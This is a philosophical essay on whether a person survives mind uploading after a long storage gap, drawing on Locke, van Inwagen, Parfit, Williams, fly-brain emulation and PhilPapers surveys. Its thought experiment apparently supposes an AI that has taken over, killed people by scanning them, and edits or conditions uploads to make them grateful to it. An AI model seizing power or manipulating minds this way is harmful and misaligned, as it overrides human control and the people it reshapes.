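For 200 years after Ana dies, her file sits in an archive and nobody runs it. Parfit's account of what matters in survival sets no limit on the length of such a delay. The delay may still seem like a reason to doubt that the upload is Ana, because if she does come back, it is hard to say where she was in the meantime.

She may have existed throughout the gap. Someone who thinks people are types can say this, because a copy of the pattern survives in the file, and so can someone who believes her soul outlived her body. Or she may have stopped existing when the scanner killed her and started again when someone ran the file. The wide and widest psychological views most naturally imply this, as does the pattern view if a person is a concrete thing. Or she may never return, as animalists would say, along with McMahan and Unger.

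Most work on interrupted existence concerns the resurrection of the dead. According to *Survivalism, Corruptionism, and Intermittent Existence in Aquinas* (2014), scholars still disagree about whether Aquinas thought that a dead person continues to exist through the soul or ceases to exist until the resurrection. Merricks argues in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul* (2001) that if people are physical things, they can have everlasting life only by coming back into existence after a gap. If Ana is a concrete physical thing and the upload is her, she too must come back into existence after a gap.

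### Two beginnings

Locke wrote that "one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence". Ana began to exist about forty years before the scan, and the upload begins to exist when someone runs the file, so the upload seems to be somebody else.

Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, replies that Locke's principle can mean two things. It may mean that nothing has two earliest moments, which is trivially true and does not rule out Ana's return. Her earliest moment still came before her childhood, even if she later stops existing and then resumes. Or it may mean that nothing can stop existing and then start again. This would rule out her return, but it is not obviously true, and anyone who thinks she has returned will deny it.

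Merricks thinks Locke meant only the trivial claim. Locke probably tied personal identity to consciousness partly to allow for life after death even if there are no immaterial souls, and a ban on gaps would have defeated that purpose. Kaufman (2016), in *Locke's Theory of Identity*, also finds that, for Locke, an organism has to exist at every moment between its beginning and its end, but a person's consciousness can have gaps. Locke said that "distance of time" does not turn one person into two, as long as the consciousness is the same.

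A theory that allows survival across a gap of centuries faces another difficulty. No brain lasts through the gap, so the theory has to rely on something that more than one person could inherit. Merricks quotes the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, who noticed this as a student in the 1720s. God could annihilate Edwards and then create two beings with all his ideas, one happy and one in torment, and they could not both be him. But this is the same problem as in the case of East and West, and it would be just as serious if the AI started both uploads a second after the scan.

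Merricks's own solution is to deny that there are any informative conditions for being the same person over time. On this view, someone could return after a gap even if nothing explained why she was the same person. This makes Ana's return possible, but it gives us no reason to think that running her file would bring her back.

### The burned manuscript

Van Inwagen gives the best-known argument against such a return in *The Possibility of Resurrection* (1978). He imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. They say that it burned in 457 and that God miraculously re-created it in 458. Van Inwagen answers that even God could have made only a perfect copy, not the same manuscript.

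It would not help if God had gathered the original atoms and put each one back in its place. As Peped's *Possibility of resurrection* (2012) summarizes the argument, the ink would then be where it was because of God's action, not Augustine's. Van Inwagen compares this to a parent who accidentally knocks down his daughter's house of blocks and can put every block back, but cannot make it the house she built.

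Van Inwagen thinks the same is true of people. The atoms in a living body are where they are because of processes inside that body. Once cremation has ended those processes, anyone who puts the atoms back is starting a new life. To reconcile this with his Christian belief in the resurrection, van Inwagen suggested that God might secretly take away each person's corpse, or just the brain, and leave a fake to decay. Zimmerman finds this about as satisfying as the idea that God buried dinosaur bones to test people's faith.

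The monks' manuscript was missing for only a year, and van Inwagen's argument would work equally well if it had been missing for a minute, because he objects to how the new manuscript came about. On his view, Ana's file is a blueprint that someone else uses to make a new person, and using it sooner would not make that person Ana.

The example may be convincing partly because a manuscript, like Goldwater's painting, is a single concrete thing. Someone who thinks Ana is more like a novel will not be persuaded, and van Inwagen's story does not show that they are wrong.

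### Watches and replicas

People who believe in interrupted existence often point to things we take apart and put back together. A jeweller dismantles a watch to clean it, and on one view the watch stops existing until the jeweller reassembles it. Merricks admits this is controversial, because the watch may exist all along as a scattered object, but he thinks the idea at least makes sense.

Olson (2015), in *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave*, accepts that a watch is the same watch after a jeweller takes it apart and reassembles it, but denies that this helps the dead. Most of the watch's structure survives on the bench, and an expert could tell from the gears and springs exactly what sort of watch they came from. If the jeweller melted the watch down, nobody could bring it back. Olson calls something "totally destroyed" when nothing about its remains would reveal what it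 had been, and he thinks that nothing can return from total destruction. For example, the bronze of the Colossus of Rhodes is long gone, and a perfect likeness built by a Las Vegas hotel would not be an ancient Greek statue.

Ana's file will still contain almost all the information about her when her remains eventually contain none. Olson does not think a record makes any difference. In his view, a teletransporter would also produce only a replica of the traveller. This seems a fair reply to the watch comparison, because the gears on the bench are parts of the watch, whereas the file was never part of Ana.

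John Hick, a philosopher of religion whom Olson mentions as an opponent, defended resurrection with three cases. In the first, a man vanishes and someone exactly like him, with all his memories, appears at the same moment in another country. In the second, the man dies, leaving a corpse at home, and the "replica" appears abroad. In the third, the replica appears in another world inhabited by the resurrected dead. Hick thought the most reasonable decision in each case would be to call the replica the same man. He allowed only one replica at a time, which avoids the problem of duplicates.

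Hick's cases show how easily we might come to treat a replica as the person who died. The man's wife would probably take the replica back as her husband, and a court might let him keep the house. Olson would say they were making an understandable mistake. But if Parfit is right that such questions can be empty, there may be nothing for them to be mistaken about, and Hick would be right to speak of a decision. If there is a real answer, we can't settle it by asking what people would find reasonable to say.

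### A cause that reaches across the gap

Zimmerman believes in souls but wants to know whether a materialist can believe in resurrection. He thinks the real problem is that nothing in the dead body directly causes the later one, not that there is a gap between them. He proposes that God could give a dying body the power to "jump" at the last minute by directly causing a living body to exist elsewhere or at a later time. He calls this the "falling elevator" model, after cartoon characters who save themselves by jumping just before the elevator hits the ground.

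Merricks's time machine example seems to work for a similar reason. A traveller presses a button, disappears and reappears years later without having existed in between. We can easily accept that this is the same person, perhaps because the traveller's condition on arrival comes directly from their condition on departure, without anyone having to build a new traveller from a description.

Ana's upload has no such direct link to her. A scanner measured her brain, an archive stored the measurements, and a computer used them to run the upload. Olson objects that a teletransporter could have produced the same man even if the traveller had never existed. But that would take an extraordinary coincidence, as with the file produced by chance. The upload's memories do depend on Ana's experiences, so there is an indirect causal link across the 200 years.

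Those who think Ana returns and those who do not disagree mainly about whether an indirect link is enough. Van Inwagen's requirement of a direct link is plausible for organisms, though *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003) defends the claim that a human organism can cease to exist, perhaps through cremation, and later live again. Supporters of the wide psychological view think people need only a reliable link to survive. Neither side's case depends on how many years the scan stays in the archive.

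### Sleep, anaesthesia and deep cold

People already live through gaps in experience, but these may not be comparable to the gap between a scan and the first run, because the brain stays active throughout. Neurons keep firing during dreamless sleep. General anaesthesia suppresses brain activity much more than sleep does, but doesn't stop it.

Surgeons can stop nearly all of a patient's brain activity. To repair the arch of the aorta, the body's largest artery, they may have to halt the patient's circulation completely. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they first cool the patient, typically to between 14 and 20°C, so that the brain needs far less oxygen. They can then usually stop the blood flow for 20 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. At these temperatures, electrodes on the scalp tend to detect no electrical activity from the brain.

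Wiley uses such operations, along with accidents in which doctors revived people who had drowned in icy water, to argue that survival does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness. Neurons stop firing below about 21°C, and one woman had cooled to less than 14°C in such an accident. Wiley infers from her temperature, not from a recording, that none of her neurons fired for an hour, yet nobody thinks that the woman who recovered was a replacement.

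These cases make it very hard to believe that a person ends whenever thinking stops, or even whenever the brain stops signalling. But the patient's brain cells were still alive, and the connections between them, which hold her memories, stayed in place. When the surgeons warmed her, the same brain started working again.

The same distinction applies to a seventeenth-century objection to Locke, that if the soul does not always think, we must wake up with a new soul every morning. The philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn answered in 1702 that a body that comes to rest and then moves again is not a new body, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains. This is a good answer about sleep, but a body at rest still exists, whereas the scanner destroyed Ana's brain.

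Van Inwagen can accept the patient's recovery. According to Atkinson (2016), in *Conceivability, possibility and the resurrection of material beings*, van Inwagen distinguishes a "disrupted" life from one that has merely been "squeezed". An organism with a squeezed life still exists and may recover. But if a corpse has been decaying at room temperature for even fifteen minutes, its life is disrupted and can never begin again. The chilled patient's life would presumably count as squeezed, while Ana's was disrupted before the archive received her file.

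### Dainton and the capacity for experience

The philosopher Barry Dainton ties a person's identity to their stream of consciousness instead of their memories. Two experiences belong to the same stream if one flows into the other, as each note of a tune flows into the next for a listener. On this view, a woman who forgot her whole past mid-tune could still be the same person, because her experience would continue without a break. The view also implies that an upload with all of Ana's memories might still be somebody else.

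Dreamless sleep is an obvious problem because it interrupts the stream. Dainton answers that a person needs only the capacity for experience. A woman in dreamless sleep has no experiences, but her brain could produce them at any moment. If it had done so all night, each would have flowed into the next. Her capacity therefore connects the evening's stream to the morning's, even though she does not use it in between.

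The chilled patient is a harder case for Dainton. No noise or shaking could wake her at 18°C, so in one sense she has lost the capacity for experience and can only regain it. A defender of Dainton could say that she still has it but the cold stops her from using it, just as a locked piano can still make music once it is unlocked. Wiley would call this special pleading, and asks at what temperature the person would be lost, since no test could tell us. The charge seems too harsh, because the structure that survives in the cold is what makes it possible to revive her. But the exact point at which a damaged or frozen brain loses its capacity may well be unclear.

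Ana's file does nothing until a computer runs it. By Kanai and Ma's test, a system that carries out a computation must itself go through the right changes of state, and a file that nobody is running does not change. So the file seems to have no capacity for experience, even if a computer running it would have that capacity. Someone might reply that the file and a suitable computer have the capacity together, because a single command would start the emulation. That is more plausible if the file is already loaded than if it sits on a shelf for two centuries before anyone builds a machine that can read it.

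If Ana's survival requires an unbroken capacity for experience, she did not survive the storage. A follower of Dainton could say that the capacity can lapse and return, but would then have to explain what makes the new capacity Ana's. Continuity of consciousness could not explain this, because nothing could sustain a stream of consciousness during storage.

### Two hundred years or one second

Animalists, psychological theorists and believers in souls would each give the same verdict on Ana's survival if the AI had run her file one second after the scan instead of 200 years later. On Dainton's view, her capacity for experience would still have lapsed. The closest continuer theory is a possible exception, because closeness depends partly on continuity in time, so a very long gap might count against the upload. But if there is no better candidate, it is unclear why 200 years would be too long.

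Chalmers makes the same point about preserved brains. If technicians froze Ana's brain and revived it 200 years later, Chalmers thinks it would be natural to compare her to someone waking from a long coma. If they scanned the frozen brain and ran the scan instead, our verdict on whether she survived would depend on what we thought of uploading in general. The delay is the same in both cases, but they differ in what lasted through it and how that led to the person who woke up.

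Pausing an emulation also suggests that time in storage does not itself prevent survival. An operator could save a running upload's exact state, switch off the computer and resume a century later. During the pause, the upload would be a file, much like the one in the archive. Anyone who thinks the same upload wakes up afterward has accepted that a person can survive a hundred years as a file. On that view, if Ana did not survive, the reason must be the move from her brain to the file, not the time in storage. Someone who thinks instead that each pause ends one person and each restart creates another would have to say so even if the pause lasted a millisecond.

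The long delay would still matter to Ana. Everyone she knew would be dead, and she might not understand the language. But people who emigrate, or who leave prison after decades, face milder versions of the same loss, and nobody doubts that they are the same people as before.

### A scan older than the death

There can also be a gap between the scan and the death. Suppose the AI scans Ana harmlessly when she is 40. She has a daughter at 42, changes her mind about many things, and dies at 50. When someone eventually runs the file, the upload believes it is 40 and does not know about the daughter.

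The length of the gap matters here because the file leaves out more of Ana's life with every day she lives after the scan. Parfit consoled the traveller with the damaged heart by pointing out that he would lose only a few days of memories, whereas the file is missing a fifth of Ana's life.

Amnesia seems to offer some reassurance. If Ana had not died at 50 but had lost her memories of the previous ten years to a head injury, she would, like the upload, believe she was 40 and fail to recognise her daughter. Her family would not think she had died. So the missing decade cannot by itself show that the upload is someone else.

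But the patient with amnesia has lost less than the upload. Amnesia usually spares skills and habits, so she may still play the piano she took up at 45, and she may still be more patient than she was before she had a child. Some of the memories may come back. More importantly, the patient continues the woman of 50, so if Ana had spent those ten years differently, the patient would be different in some of these ways. The upload would be exactly the same, because it continues Ana as she was at 40.

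The comparison would not have reassured Locke. As Kaufman explains, Locke would say that a man who has permanently lost all consciousness of part of his past is the same man as the one who lived through it, but not the same person. Most people reject this view of amnesia, and modern psychological theories avoid it by relying on chains of connections. But a chain from the dying Ana to the upload has to run back to the day of the scan and then forwards again, and allowing such chains would also give East a self-interested reason to worry about West's toothache.

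On stage theory, Ana could perhaps be right to say at 40 that she will wake up as the upload but wrong to say so at 50, because her later stages did not lead to it. Chalmers suggests that a closest continuer theorist might accept an upload as the original person once the original body is gone. That is doubtful if we trace Ana step by step, since the upload does not closely continue the person she had become by 50.

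Wiley thinks we should ask questions of personal identity only about the past. The upload can ask who it used to be, and the answer is Ana at 40. Wiley considers "Who will I become?" a badly formed question because one person may have several successors. But the dying Ana wants to know whether she has anything to look forward to, and the upload will not remember her asking because it was made from the earlier scan.

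## Partial, compressed and edited simulations

A scan made before someone dies leaves out the end of her life, but a simulation can fall short of the person even if the scan is recent. The simulation may lack part of the brain because the scanner damaged that part or someone deleted some of the file to save space. The program may cover the whole brain but model it crudely. Or the AI may change the file on purpose, for example to make Ana less angry about what it did.

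Damage, a crude model or deliberate editing could each leave the upload with no memory of Ana's twenties. If survival depends only on how much of her psychology is left, the reason for the loss makes no difference. In practice, though, these causes tend to remove different things. Damage removes whatever was in one region, while a crude model loses a little detail everywhere. An editor can choose what to remove and can replace it with something else.

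### What models of fly brains leave out

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" the brain of a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the connections between neurons) and controls a virtual body in a physics simulator. The company's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the fly as a work in progress that relies on other researchers' wiring diagram and brain models. According to the start-up site Startbase, the brain model uses simplified neurons and has no hormonal states, learning or plasticity (a brain's ability to change its own connections).

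Two weeks after the announcement, researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring diagram could also control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain, let alone the brain of one particular fly.

In September 2026, a team from Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. People were soon posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with public code and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The virtual fly that played Beat Saber had trained so heavily on one piece of music that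 it hardly used its vision and could not play any other piece. Some projects added a controller so flexible that the brain map was irrelevant.

Mineault explains how modellers fill in what a wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of each connection. In the simplest approach, which Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same settings. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error.

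Even this model displays some simple fly behaviour. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas mammals depend more on learning. A modeller who fills the gaps in a fly's file with standard values may still get something that acts like a fly, and the original fly probably differed little from others. If an AI filled the gaps in Ana's file with values typical of human neurons, the upload might talk and reason well but lack much of the learning that made her distinctive.

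Researchers are much further from emulating a human brain. The largest piece mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Recent methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128, and an AI storing billions of scans would have good reason to use them. Compression need not harm Ana if it discards only details that don't affect how her brain works, but nobody yet knows which details those are. Glial cells, which support neurons, may matter, and so may particular proteins and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits.

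Suppose the AI ran a complete copy of Ana's brain without plasticity, as in the fly model. The upload would wake with her memories and character and might manage a short conversation, but it could not form lasting memories. It might have to learn every day that her family was dead. On the psychological view, Ana could still survive, because the upload would keep her old memories, beliefs and traits from one day to the next. People with severe amnesia survive in a similar condition. But she could never get to know anyone new, or carry out a plan that required remembering what she did the day before.

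### Replicas built from interviews and records

An AI could also try to recreate people it had never scanned. Brunet (2026) reports in *Identity from the Outside* that agents built from interviews can already match individual people's survey answers at a substantial fraction of the rate at which those people match their own answers when asked again. Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If a replica matches 60 of her original answers, its score is 60 divided by 80, or 75 per cent.

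A replica can score highly and still differ greatly from Ana. In this example, it could score 100 per cent and still get one answer in five wrong. Some of its success might come from knowing what people of Ana's age, country and politics usually say. The score also doesn't cover anything the survey left out, such as what her mother's kitchen smelled like.

Brunet distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human in general. A convincing fictional character could pass a short conversational test without resembling anyone. The result of such a test also depends on the judge, because a spouse knows far more than a stranger. Brunet conjectures that general style and values would satisfy a stranger for a short time, but that over months a replica would become detectable because it would not change as the person would have. A good replica of Ana should have the same range of likely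 responses as she would, but it does not have to make the same choices, since she could have developed in several ways.

Even a replica that passed this test might have few psychological connections to Ana. If she told an interviewer about a holiday, the replica could describe it, but only because it had her description, like Parfit's climber, who seems to remember a shout because his companion told him about it. On the wide psychological view, Ana would probably not survive as such a replica, since interviews do not reliably preserve what people never mention. The widest view allows any cause, but it still requires enough connections, and a few hours of interviews leave out most of a life.

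### Fear of pain after a change of mind

These cases suggest that the more of her psychology Ana loses, the less she survives. Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives the best-known reason to doubt this. A captor tells you he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first make you forget the warning, but you are still frightened, because people can suffer pain they have forgotten to expect. Then he says he will wipe out all your memories, and finally that he will replace them with another living person's. Williams thinks you should still fear the torture, and should also dread the loss of your mind.

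Williams then sets out the possibilities in order. In each case, torture follows the procedure:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He acquires memories of a life that nobody has lived.
4. His new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. The captor gets them by copying B's brain, which leaves B unchanged.
6. The captor also puts A's memories and character into B.

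A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case. Giving him invented memories doesn't seem to remove that reason, and it doesn't seem to matter where the memories come from. The last step changes only what happens to B. So it seems that A should fear the pain in every case.

But Williams began the article by describing the last case differently. Two people, A and B, enter a machine, and each body comes out with the other person's memories and character. Beforehand, each chooses, for selfish reasons, which body will receive $100,000 and which will be tortured. It seems sensible for A to want B's body to get the money, because the person in it will remember making that choice and be glad. The two descriptions support opposite conclusions about the same procedure, and Williams finds it disturbing that he doesn't know which choice would be wise.

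His argument for fear relies on the fact that pain depends very little on character or belief. If the AI planned to cure Ana's fear of heights and then put her on a mountain, she would have less reason to dread the mountain. But replacing her memories would not make a burn hurt less.

Throughout these cases, A's body survives and remains capable of feeling pain. The closest equivalent for an upload is an emulation that is already running. If the AI tells Ana's upload that it will erase its memories and then hurt it, the upload seems to have as much reason to be afraid as A does. The argument is harder to apply if the AI edits the stored file before running it. Ana's brain is gone by then and nobody is conscious in the archive, so no subject persists through the change. Williams's argument therefore does not show that the living Ana should fear what will happen to an edited upload, though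 it does suggest that editing an upload once it is awake will not spare it any pain.

### Three spectra

Parfit turns Williams's example into a long series of cases, the Psychological Spectrum. A surgeon has many switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories and a little of his character with Napoleon's. If the surgeon flips one switch, the patient survives. It is hard to believe that flipping one more could ever end his existence, so he apparently survives even when the surgeon flips them all. That would mean someone can survive without any psychological continuity, as long as his brain survives.

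In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of the patient's brain and body with exact duplicates of the old cells. He survives a 1 per cent replacement, and a 100 per cent replacement is like teletransportation. The same reasoning suggests that he survives even when his whole brain is new. This supports the opposite view, that psychological continuity is enough without the original brain.

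Someone could accept both conclusions and say that either kind of continuity is enough. Parfit blocks this with the Combined Spectrum, the series of operations that gradually turned Ana into another woman. She obviously doesn't survive the last of them, so something must be wrong with the reasoning that no small change can make the difference between surviving and not surviving.

A believer in souls, such as Swinburne, can accept a sharp borderline between survival and death. We could also draw a line ourselves, as we might decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. But an arbitrary line could not justify treating the case on one side as ordinary survival and the case on the other as ordinary death.

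Parfit prefers to say that survival is indeterminate in the middle of the spectrum. Williams objects that this answer is no use to a person facing torture. If she learned that one of five people would be hurt, she could hope it would be someone else, and events would show whether it was. In the middle of the spectrum, no event could show whether the person hurt is her. If she imagines how the pain will feel to her, she has assumed that it will be hers, and if she refuses to imagine this, she seems to have assumed that it won't.

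Williams is right that indeterminacy gives the person being scanned little guidance about what to feel. But our difficulty in imagining an outcome doesn't prove there is a hidden fact about it.

The remaining option is that survival comes in degrees. This would avoid the need to draw a line between surviving and not surviving, and psychological studies have found that people think someone can partly survive a change. Pain is again a difficulty, because it is hard to understand how a person in severe pain could be partly Ana, even if someone drifting in and out of consciousness can be partly in pain. It makes more sense to say that Ana can have more or less reason to care about the upload. This explains what matters to her, but not whether the upload is numerically identical to her.

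Parfit expected that surgeons would never be able to perform most of these operations. An AI with two people's files could perhaps create something similar by changing one file into the other. It would have to understand how brains store particular memories and traits, and then replace one person's with the other's a few at a time. It could not simply average the files, because two human brains do not match neuron for neuron, and a mixture might not work as a mind.

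### Ten small edits

Suppose Ana's upload begins with 1,000 direct connections to her, and that 500 are enough for strong connectedness. Ten times, the AI runs the upload for a day and then replaces 200 of its memories, beliefs and traits overnight, so each version keeps 80 per cent of the connections to the version before. If the edits fall at random on old and new material, about 11 per cent of the original connections (0.8^10) are left at the end.

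The result would be very different if the AI chose what to replace. It could change the same 200 items each time, or always remove what remained of Ana.

| Number of edits | Original connections left if edits are random | Left if each edit changes the same items | Left if each edit targets what remains of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 512 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 410 | 800 | 200 |
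| 5 | 328 | 800 | 0 |
| 10 | 107 | 800 | 0 |

A continuity theory gives the same verdict in every column, because each version is strongly connected to the one before it, forming an unbroken chain back to Ana. If she survived as the first upload, she survives as the last, even if none of her original psychology is left. A defender can point to Reid's old general, who has few connections to the boy in the orchard but is still the same person.

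The general, however, changed in the course of living his life. Parfit notes that on the narrow version of the psychological criterion, radical changes of character preserve continuity if they result from growing older or responding to experience, but unwanted changes from tampering with the brain do not. The narrow version already denies that any upload is Ana, but someone who accepts uploading could borrow this distinction and require that an upload change mainly through its own experience.

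Parfit counts connections over a day, so on his view Ana's survival also depends on the timing of the edits. If the AI made all ten random edits in one afternoon, only 107 connections would hold over that day, and the chain would break. If it edited the stored file ten times without running it, there would be no intermediate people to form the chain. Running each version for a day before the next edit would preserve continuity, but the final upload would be almost the same, so it is hard to believe that those days could determine whether Ana survives.

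A theory that gives more weight to connectedness avoids this result. It implies that Ana has much less reason to care about the last upload than about the first, however slowly the AI works. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity "both in theory and in practice". But identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because strong connectedness isn't transitive. With random edits, Ana is strongly connected to the upload after three edits, and that upload is strongly connected to the one after six. But Ana has only 262 connections to the upload after six edits, which is too few for strong connectedness.

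It is also unclear whether Ana should care less about the last upload's pain in proportion to what she has lost. If the AI is going to burn the upload, Williams would say she should fear either all of that pain or none of it. Counting connections also treats them all as equal, but forgetting a bus journey seems much less serious than losing one's conscience.

### Which losses people think matter most

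*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider most important to identity. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, Jim is mentally unchanged, cannot recognise objects, has no memory of his own past, has no desires, or has no moral conscience. Participants rated whether he was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

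The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Only the last was above the neutral point of 4.

In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 to 100 per cent. The averages were 60.7 per cent for moral traits, 51.8 for personality, 40.4 for desires, 39.2 for memories and 37.7 for perception. Ratings differed widely between memories, with 21.7 per cent for losing memories of commuting to work and 53.4 for losing cherished memories of time with parents.

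Strohminger and Nichols found the same priority for moral traits when they asked about a soul moving to a new body, about reincarnation, and about an old friend after 40 years apart. When participants had to guess which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they chose honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it and intelligence in 38 per cent. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in 2025, according to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

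The pattern also appears among people who have watched a relative change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger and Nichols later recruited 248 people whose family members had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The results, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, indicate that damage to moral faculties did most to make patients seem like different people, while amnesia had no measurable effect.

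These findings are awkward for Locke, but they may not concern numerical identity. When people say that Jim is no longer Jim, they may mean only that he has changed a lot. *One but not the same* supports this criticism with two preregistered studies. It also mentions a 2015 finding by Kevin Tobia that people's judgments of identity depend on whether someone's morals have changed for better or worse. It would be strange if a man could survive becoming kind but not becoming cruel. The experiments are probably better evidence of what people value in themselves and others than of when someone ceases to exist.

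### Editing people to approve of the AI

Suppose the AI wants Ana's upload to be grateful to it. It could delete her memories of the takeover, give her false ones in which the robots came to rescue her, or leave her memories alone and remove whatever makes her object to killing.

If Strohminger and Nichols's participants are a guide, most people would think that removing Ana's conscience changed her a great deal. In the experiment with pills, losing empathy for other people's suffering scored 64.3 per cent. Losing traumatic memories scored 65.5 per cent, so deleting Ana's memories of the takeover might seem just as drastic. Morality mattered more than memory on average, but an AI trying to win Ana's approval would be deleting traumatic memories rather than typical ones.

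The verdict could be much milder under Parfit's definition, because the edit might alter only a few dozen memories and attitudes out of thousands and leave the upload strongly connected to Ana. Someone who thinks her conscience is essential to her would have to give some connections more weight than others instead of just counting them. Greenblatt might count Ana as dead however small the edit was, because Ana would not have accepted it. On the psychological view, it seems more accurate to say that Ana survived and that the AI did something terrible to her.

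People might also disagree about whether Ana still exists because they disagree about the AI. Tobia's finding suggests that someone who thought the takeover was for the best might see a wiser Ana, while someone horrified by it might say she was gone, even though her existence can't depend on their opinions of the takeover.

The AI might not need to edit the file. It could run the upload for a thousand years and control everything the upload saw and heard until the upload came to approve. Each day's change would be small and would come from the upload's own experience, so continuity would hold even if changes from tampering did not count. But most of Ana's original connections might be gone by the end.

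The upload's gratitude also could not reassure Ana before the scan. Williams observes that the prospect of "contented madness" appalls many people, though it would not once they were mad. If the AI told Ana that she would thank it later, she could fully believe it and be more frightened than before.

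## What philosophers, practitioners and the public believe

Much of the argument about Ana relies on intuitions about imaginary cases, and people's intuitions differ. Two large polls of professional philosophers give some idea of how opinion divides. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,785 philosophers completed the more recent poll in late 2020, about 23 per cent of those invited. The invited group was mostly academics in English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English.

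One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Another offered the same two answers for a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% | 1,575 |

The figures for survival and death include people who only leaned towards an answer. They leave out anyone who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

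PhilPapers also asked 1,615 philosophers about personal identity, and 43.7 per cent favoured a psychological view, 19.1 per cent a biological view and 14.9 per cent a further-fact view. The psychological view gives Ana her best chance of surviving, yet philosophers who think uploading is death outnumber those who think it is survival by about two to one.

### Why uploading does worse than teletransportation

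Hardly anyone doubts that the traveller who arrives on Mars is conscious, but many philosophers are unsure whether an upload can be. Chalmers expects psychological theorists to be optimistic about uploading only if they accept that it can. In the 2020 survey, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it, and the rest did neither. In the same survey, 67.1 per cent said that the system in Searle's Chinese room does not understand Chinese.

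The answers fit this explanation. Philosophers who were more willing to attribute consciousness to AI systems were also more likely to say that people survive uploading. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between holding a psychological view of identity and answering "survival" was also 0.36. Neither correlation is strong enough to predict an individual philosopher's answer.

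Chalmers adds that biological theorists have even more reason to reject uploading than teletransportation. Someone might argue that the human organism a teletransporter produces is the same one that entered it, but nobody could argue that a computer program is the same organism.

Differences in who answered the two questions seem to explain little of the gap. PhilPapers put the teletransporter question to everyone, but required only a random sixth of participants to consider uploading. The others who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions, and might have been unusually keen on the subject. Even so, 51.7 per cent of the random group chose death, compared with 49.4 per cent of everyone who saw the uploading question, counting people who skipped it or did not know the issue.

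The survey's wording may matter more. "Brain replaced by digital emulation" could describe either what happened to Ana or surgeons replacing a brain one neuron at a time over several years. Chalmers has far fewer doubts that a person would survive the gradual procedure. If some respondents were thinking of gradual replacement, the survey probably overstates support for the view that Ana survived.

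### How far a theory predicts the verdict

The earlier PhilPapers survey, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers. It had no question about uploading, but Chalmers reports how supporters of each theory of personal identity answered the teletransporter question.

| View of personal identity | Share of all respondents | Said survival | Said death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
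| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Psychological theorists were 34 per cent of the sample, and 67 per cent of them chose survival. Those who did made up about 23 per cent of the whole sample and roughly six in ten of the philosophers who chose survival. The theory someone holds is a good guide to their answer.

It is not a perfect guide, as more than a fifth of the psychological theorists thought the traveller would die. They may have accepted Parfit's narrow criterion, which requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, or worried that a machine able to make one replica could make two. It is harder to see why an eighth of the biological theorists chose survival. They may have thought that an organism could survive having all its matter replaced at once, or meant only that the traveller would have lost nothing important.

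Philosophers may also choose a theory to fit their judgment about the case. Someone already sure that the traveller wakes up on Mars has a reason to adopt a psychological theory, and someone sure that he dies has a reason to reject it. The table would look much the same whichever way they had reasoned.

Chalmers gives the overall figure for survival in 2009 as 38 per cent, which appears to be slightly too high, though not by enough to affect his point. In *Who Are You?*, the physicist Carroll (2009) reported that 337 of the 931 philosophers (36 per cent) chose survival and 290 (31 per cent) chose death. Leaving out people who skipped the question would not explain the difference, because a total small enough to raise survival to 38 per cent would also raise death to about 33 per cent, and Chalmers gives 31.

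### Whether philosophers have changed their minds

The share choosing death was 31 per cent in the first survey and 40 per cent in the second. PhilPapers warns against comparing the headline results, because the 2020 survey covered a much wider range of departments and used a different method to calculate percentages.

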